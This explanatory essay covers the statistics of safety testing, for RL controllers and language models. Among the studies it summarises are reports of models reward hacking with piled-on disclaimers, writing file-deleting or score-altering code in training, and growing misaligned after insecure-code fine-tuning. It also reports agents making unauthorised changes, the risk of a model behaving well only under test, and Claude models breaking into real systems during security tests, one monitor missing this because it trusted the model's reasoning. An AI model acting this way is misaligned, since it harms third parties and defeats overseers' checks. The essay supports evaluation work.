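*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tests far more than most papers, with ten seeds per method and 1,000 test episodes for each. Its new method, PS2-RL, first trains a recovery policy that steers the machine back to a region known to be safe. It then trains the main policy behind a filter that adjusts any action that might make recovery impossible. Besides the quadcopter, the paper tests a simulated vehicle that must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path that swings out to 2.5 metres.

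PS2-RL had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either task. If the episodes were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But there were only ten training runs, so the share of runs that would produce an unsafe policy could still be as high as 26%. More test episodes would not lower that figure.

The 10,000 episodes are not fully independent either. The paper indicates that every policy started from the same 1,000 positions. A position that causes trouble for every policy therefore had only 1,000 chances to appear, and the upper bound on the share of such positions is 0.3%. In another experiment, with three limits at once, all ten runs shared one recovery policy, so they provide no evidence about how often training such a policy goes wrong.

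PS2-RL's safety is also supported by a theorem, which guarantees safety for any policy behind the filter, provided that the equations of motion are exactly known and the machine starts somewhere the recovery policy can handle. The test mainly checks that the software does what the theorem assumes. The high-penalty version of SAC also completed 10,000 episodes of the driving task without a violation, but it has no such theorem, so the 26% figure still applies to it. Its quadcopter policies, trained with the same penalty, violated the ceiling by up to 4 millimetres.

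The paper's intervals do not reflect this uncertainty. For both methods on the driving task, the paper reports a per-run safety rate of 100% with a 95% interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap again produces an interval of zero width because it resamples ten identical results. Adding the zero-violation bound would give a range of 74% to 100% for the share of safe training runs.

Other methods failed in ways that could be detected without an interval. On the driving task, 64.2% of CPO's episodes were safe, but at least one of its ten policies was never safe. Its largest violation in an episode averaged 7 metres and reached 76.94 metres, more than forty times the distance from the centre of the lane to its edge. SAC with a Lagrangian penalty was safe in only 30.0% of episodes, less than half CPO's share, but its largest violation was 1.03 metres, and CPO's was about 75 times as large.

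A particular PS2-RL policy's 1,000 clean episodes bound its violation rate at 0.3%, which is useful to someone installing that policy. The 26% matters more to someone who plans to retrain the system. Reusing a seed that worked doesn't solve the problem, because Agarwal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between two sets of 100 runs with identical seeds. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations were enough to make the runs diverge.

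Lowering the upper bound from 26% to 5% would take 59 clean training runs. The main training stage for the driving task takes 4.35 hours on one graphics processor, so 59 runs would take about 11 days. That is practical here, but not for systems whose training takes weeks.

### Episodes within runs

The gap between 0.03% and 26% comes from clustering. Episodes from one policy tend to be safe or unsafe together, so they carry less information than the same number of episodes from different policies. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how to handle this for AI agents that attempt each of many tasks several times. The same mathematics applies to training runs with several test episodes each. If there are $M$ runs with $N$ episodes each, and $\rho$ is the true share of safe episodes for a run, the variance of the overall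 average $\bar{p}$ is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\text{Var}(\rho)}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN} .$$

The first term comes from differences between runs, and the second from chance within each run. More episodes per run reduce only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. Increasing the attempts to 100 per task shrank the incorrect figure further but barely changed the correct one.

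The error can be much larger in safety tests. Of CPO's ten quadcopter policies, seven were always safe and three were never safe. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and a safety rate between 69% and 71%. Treating the ten runs as the independent units instead gives a standard error of 15 points and a range from about 35% to 100%.

Clustering is not always this strong. On the driving task, model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery policy when an action looks dangerous, was safe in 97.8% of episodes overall and 96.8% for its worst policy. Chance alone would produce roughly this spread if all ten policies were equally safe, so pooling the episodes does little harm. Readers need the results for each run to tell how strong the clustering is, which is a good reason to publish them.

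Two systems with the same average can also behave very differently in repeated use. Milletarì and Kundu analyse pass^k, the probability that $k$ attempts in a row all succeed. If each of CPO's policies had been safe in 70% of its episodes, the chance of ten safe flights in a row would be 0.7^10, or 3%. If seven policies were always safe and three never were, the chance for a policy picked at random would be 70%, and a few test flights would identify the unsafe ones. Occasional failures in every policy are harder to screen out, because each policy passes most short tests.

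Milletarì and Kundu warn that when every attempt at a task succeeds, or every one fails, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for that task, even though the true probability may not be exactly one or zero. They also distinguish between estimating performance on a fixed set of tasks and estimating it on tasks the agent has not yet encountered. More attempts can make the uncertainty for the fixed set arbitrarily small, but they cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

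## Language models: checkpoints, repeated runs and incidents

Safety tests of language models usually have no cost limit. A judge, often another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe, and the published unsafe rate is the share labeled unsafe. An episode here is one response to a question or one attempt at a task using software tools. Like a robot's cost, the unsafe rate can rise and fall during training, and a small test can just as easily miss a rare failure.

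### Harmful programs during training

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, trained language models to write code and looked for harmful programs that the reward did not require, such as ones that deleted files or altered the recorded accuracy. The training software ran each program to compute the reward, so a harmful program could do damage before anyone tested the finished model. Depending on the test, the text added to the models' instructions was an explicit order to do harm or only background, such as a warning that developers might abandon a model that performed badly.

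One plot shows the share of harmful outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each of 60 training steps. The instructions in this test told the model to leak sensitive information. When the reward depended only on solving the programming problem, the share fell quickly and then settled at a low level above zero. With an added reward for following instructions, the share rose.

Both results reflect what the reward favored rather than a change in the priority the model gave to safety. The share fell because the model tended to write purely harmful code, which did not solve the programming problem and so earned little reward. A more capable model that could solve the problem and leak the data in the same program would lose no reward. The share rose when the model was rewarded for obeying instructions, because the instructions in this test were harmful. The curves cover only one model and one test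 case, but they show how much the trend can depend on the reward.

A table of final checkpoints would make the first training run look almost safe because it would omit the early steps, when harmful outputs were most common. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' main score counts a training run as risky if harmful code appears even once. Llama reached 74.4% on this score when its instructions contained only background information. Like the maxima described earlier, the score grows with the length of training, and it doesn't show whether harmful outputs were common or rare.

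### Is a three-point rise a spike?

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. Their method normally adds a safety instruction during training. In an exploratory training run without it, the unsafe rate was 18.3% at iteration 10, then 21.4%, 19.7%, 17.6% and 16.3% at iterations 20, 30, 40 and 50. On a graph, this would look like a brief spike followed by steady improvement.

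Whether the rise is real depends on the number of responses behind each rate, which the paper does not give. If each checkpoint produced $n$ independent responses, the standard error of the difference between the first two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.183 \times 0.817 + 0.214 \times 0.786}{n}} \approx \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 200 responses per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 percentage points, more than the rise of 3.1. A rise of this size would reach the usual 95% threshold only with about 1,270 responses per checkpoint. The variation across all five checkpoints could also be noise. With about 400 responses per checkpoint, chance alone would typically scatter the rates this widely even if the true rate never changed.

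The paper's other results show how large this noise can be. When Latif and colleagues evaluated the same finished checkpoints twice with the same recorded settings, one tuned model was 3.0 points worse than the original model the first time and 5.5 points better the second time. They then switched to eight responses for each of 200 requests, which gave 95% intervals of about ±2 points around each difference. A test of that size could probably distinguish a rise of 3.1 points from noise, but nothing indicates that the exploratory run used a test that large.

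Their tests of OLMo 3, a family of open models, give better evidence of changes between checkpoints. The developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning. In the branch trained to reason at length, the unsafe rate on the SORRY-Bench test was 8.9% after fine-tuning, rose after preference optimisation, and fell to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the 8.9% and 7.6% figures would show a small improvement and miss the rise in between.

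In the branch trained for ordinary instructions, the final checkpoint was clearly less safe than an earlier one. The unsafe rate on another test, AILuminate, rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end. With 1,200 requests, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate on SORRY-Bench also rose, from 3.0% to 3.9%, but with 440 requests that is a difference of about four responses. A report on the final model would give its unsafe rate correctly, but readers would not learn that the developers had a safer version two stages earlier.

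### Misalignment that appears late

The problem is sometimes worst at the final checkpoint. Models trained to write code with security flaws sometimes begin to give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To investigate when this happens, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They saved a checkpoint every few steps and had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

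In one training run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the secure and insecure versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill. Reporting only the final checkpoint would still show the misalignment, but it would hide an earlier checkpoint that had nearly all of the skill and no detectable misalignment.

The timing of misalignment depends on what the model learns. When the training data contained reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test, usually much earlier in training. The final checkpoint still showed the problem, but stopping early enough to prevent it meant losing much of the trained skill.

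Results also differed between seeds. Only two of the 12 models had a statistically significant gap with both seeds after training on insecure code. Three others had a significant gap with one seed, and one model lacked a result for its second seed. The table shows the five models with a significant gap. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally aligned, and values under 0.05 count as significant.

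| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

A team that trained Llama-3.1-70B only with seed 100 would have reported no significant misalignment. But the seeds disagree less than the table suggests. All ten gaps are positive, and the seed 100 result for Llama misses the significance threshold by 0.001. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9. The difference of 0.95 between its seeds therefore has a standard error of about 1.4, so the two seeds may well have produced equally misaligned models.

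The same threshold weakens the paper's advice on when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein work backwards from the end of training and call the latest checkpoint without a significant gap "safe". If the seven checkpoints before the final one are all misaligned, and each is tested independently with an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 79% chance that at least one will pass. This is unlikely to matter for DeepSeek-V3.1, because the gap changed so sharply and the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 with both seeds. It matters more for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, whose "safe" checkpoint was at step 36 of 40. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new sentences would show whether it had passed by chance.

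### Choosing checkpoints by the tests they pass

AI companies also test checkpoints, which they often call snapshots, during training so that they can fix problems before release. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview was learning to collect rewards without doing what those rewards were meant to encourage. The model piled on disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty, for instance. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour and changed the training tasks.

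Testing the final model could not reveal what happened in those three days, because the final model was not built on that training. A training curve that joined the earlier checkpoint to the resumed training would also leave them out. Discarding the training was sensible, and testing only at the end would have been worse. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to cheat on training tasks until late in training.

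But repeated testing also makes a pass less informative. If a company keeps adjusting a model and repeating the same tests until it passes, the released checkpoint will have passed whether or not it is safe. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves on 1% of questions and the test has 100 questions. The model will pass 37% of the time. If a safe model always passes, a pass on the first attempt is 2.7 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the company runs up to three tests, and its adjustments between them have no effect, the unsafe model will pass at least once 75% of the time, and a pass is only 1.3 times as likely from a safe model.

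A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint removes this kind of luck, but the adjustments may still have taught the model to behave well only in situations like those in the test, which is a harder problem to solve. New questions of the same type would catch a model that had memorised the old ones, but not one that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

The objection matters more when the tests steer training more closely. A company has better evidence if it keeps some tests out of its training decisions, or if its testers invent new situations for each checkpoint. Even then, if it stops training when the testers run out of ideas, it has selected a model in which those testers cannot find violations.

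A model that hides its misbehaviour skilfully at the end of training probably hid it clumsily at some earlier point, so consistently clean results across many checkpoints are more convincing than one clean result at the end. Companies publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Readers could judge the selection problem much better if the card gave the results for every tested checkpoint and identified the tests that had influenced training.

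### Successful tasks with unauthorised changes

Averages over test episodes can hide failures even when there is only one checkpoint. Tests of AI agents often record only whether the agent completed its task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also checks whether the agent changed anything without the user's permission. In one of its 201 office tasks, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails match. An agent that picks one without asking may appear to have completed the task even if it forwarded the wrong email.

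Eleven language models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 attempts. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of attempts, and 12.8% of those successful attempts included an unauthorised change. A table of success rates would count the attempts with unauthorised changes as successes.

The 12.8% overstates how often an ordinary successful attempt includes a violation. Forty-five of the tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so the correct response is to ask a question. Because these tasks have no goal to check, every attempt counts as successful by default. Of the 495 attempts at them, 38.8% (about 192) included an unauthorised change, which is about three-quarters of the roughly 252 violations counted in the 12.8%. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful attempts included an unauthorised change (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

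That interval covers uncertainty about the choice of tasks, but not about whether an agent would behave the same way on a second attempt, because each agent had only one. The definition of a violation is also strict, and counting only changes visible outside the workplace lowers the violation rate over all attempts from 15.2% to 7.6%.

The comparison between models depends less on the exact definition. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, so they would look about equal in a table of success rates, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. In a smaller experiment with three models, a rule that required confirmation reduced violations by 52% to 71% but lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Someone who saw only the success rates would conclude that the rule had made the agents worse.

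Missing answers can distort an average in a similar way. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Latif and colleagues point out that counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although a model that runs out of space before answering has not refused the request.

### Asking the same question again

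A language model can refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, put about 225 safety questions to four models and collected three responses to each question from each model. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word. In 81.7% of the question-model pairs, none of the three responses failed. With up to 100 responses per question, some of these pairs failed occasionally, even at temperature 0.

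Three clean responses to a question are weak evidence that the model handles it safely, because the failure rate on that question could still be as high as 63% by the zero-violation bound described earlier.

Broadwater concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the failure rate. That doesn't follow from the paper's own statistical model, which treats each response as an independent event with a fixed probability of failure. Under that model, the expected share of failures is the same in three responses as in 100, so a small sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average rate. The chance of seeing at least one failure does rise with the number of responses, so counting the questions with no observed failure in a small sample makes the language model look safer than it is.

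The results also suggest that most failures came from questions that a model got wrong nearly every time, and three responses are usually enough to find those. The average failure rate in the three-response test was 14.4%, but only 18.3% of combinations had any failures, so those combinations failed in about 79% of their responses (14.4 / 18.3). If every combination had failed 14.4% of the time, only 63% of them would have had three clean responses, compared with the 81.7% that did.

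When failures cluster by question, asking more questions improves the estimate of the average failure rate more than repeating the same ones, for the same reason as with episodes clustered within runs. Repeating questions still helps find those that only occasionally get unsafe answers. If a question gets an unsafe answer 1% of the time and 10,000 people ask it, about 100 of them will get an unsafe answer.

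### Rare harm in the average reward

Averaging can also make a model less safe during training. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can carry out a harmless request directly or check for a hidden danger first. The danger is rare and checking always lowers the reward slightly, so acting directly gets a higher reward on average. Harmful episodes made up only 2% to 10% of the weight in the average reward.

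They trained several models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. They compared it with their own method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), which gives the worst attempts much more weight. The table shows results for the model Qwen3-8B on CAPE-Bench, where a hidden fact determines whether the requested action breaks a rule. The danger is present in 10% of episodes, and the third column of figures is the second multiplied by 0.1.

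| Training | Tasks completed without danger present | Harm with danger present | Harm in all episodes | Harm at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 31.2% | 3.1% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 85.9% | 86.3% | 8.6% | 73.9% |
| TAP | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GRPO raised task completion by 21 percentage points, but when the danger was present, the trained model caused harm almost three times as often as before training. Across all episodes, the rate of harm rose by 5.5 points, so a summary based on that figure could make the trade-off look reasonable.

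A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth causes harm. The harmful attempt then has a rescaled reward of $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. TAP keeps the rescaling but gives an attempt with rescaled reward $z_i$ the weight

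$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}} .$$

In this example, the harmful attempt gets 98% of the weight, compared with 12.5% if all eight counted equally.

TAP did much less well on SafeTask, a second benchmark that Dong and colleagues built. All three models they tested caused less harm when trained with TAP than with GRPO, but still caused harm in 57% to 82% of dangerous episodes. For OLMo-3-7B, telling the untrained model to be careful worked slightly better than TAP, with harm in 80.0% of dangerous episodes compared with 81.6%.

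These rates cover only dangerous episodes, which made up about 12% of all episodes on SafeTask. A harm rate of 80% in dangerous episodes therefore corresponds to roughly 10% of all episodes. Readers need to know which rate a table reports, because confusing the two would be misleading.

### Four incidents in the transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

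The company found the incidents in stages:

1. **First scan:** Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed internet access was possible. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July.
2. **Missed transcripts:** In August, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.
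3. **Wider search:** Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents involved seven test runs, each one long attempt by a model at a security exercise. Three incidents were single runs, and the other spanned four runs of the same exercise. One incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and another involved an internal research model. A safety report that covered only the final versions of released models would leave out both.

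#### What the transcripts added

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, because none of them included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no intended solution within its limits. In an exercise like this, the model has to find a hidden piece of information on the target machine. A score that records only whether the model succeeded cannot show that it entered someone else's system along the way.

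A review of sampled transcripts could easily have missed the incidents too. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests closely, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If a reviewer picks 1% of runs at random, the chance of including at least one of seven particular runs is about 7%. With a 10% sample, it is 52%.

Even a complete transcript needs interpretation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, the company decided it had relied too heavily on those statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. One kind of automated monitor would have missed the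 incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because it classified the situation as not real based on the model's written reasoning.

A transcript also records only one of the ways a run could have gone. The internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the repeats. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

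#### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Any rate calculated from these numbers depends almost entirely on the choice of denominator. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. The three incidents from the first scan involved six runs, and six in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, roughly 3,000 times as high. The larger collection includes many transcripts in which such an incident was impossible or very unlikely, and the smaller one was incomplete. A useful denominator would be the number of security tests in which a model had internet access by mistake. Readers could infer little even from that rate about everyday use, where people do not normally tell the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are active.

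The number of incidents is also uncertain. The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is a sensible check but a small sample. By the same reasoning as the zero-violation bound, a search that misses up to 53% of incidents would still have at least a 5% chance of finding all four. The check is even weaker if knowledge of those incidents helped Anthropic design the search. Still, the search may have missed nothing, and the most serious incidents are probably the easiest to detect.

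Anthropic also built simulated versions of the situation, which estimate how often a model misbehaves once it is in that situation. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures suggest that the newer models are safer in this situation, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. The overall risk also depends on how often the situation arises, which a simulation cannot measure.
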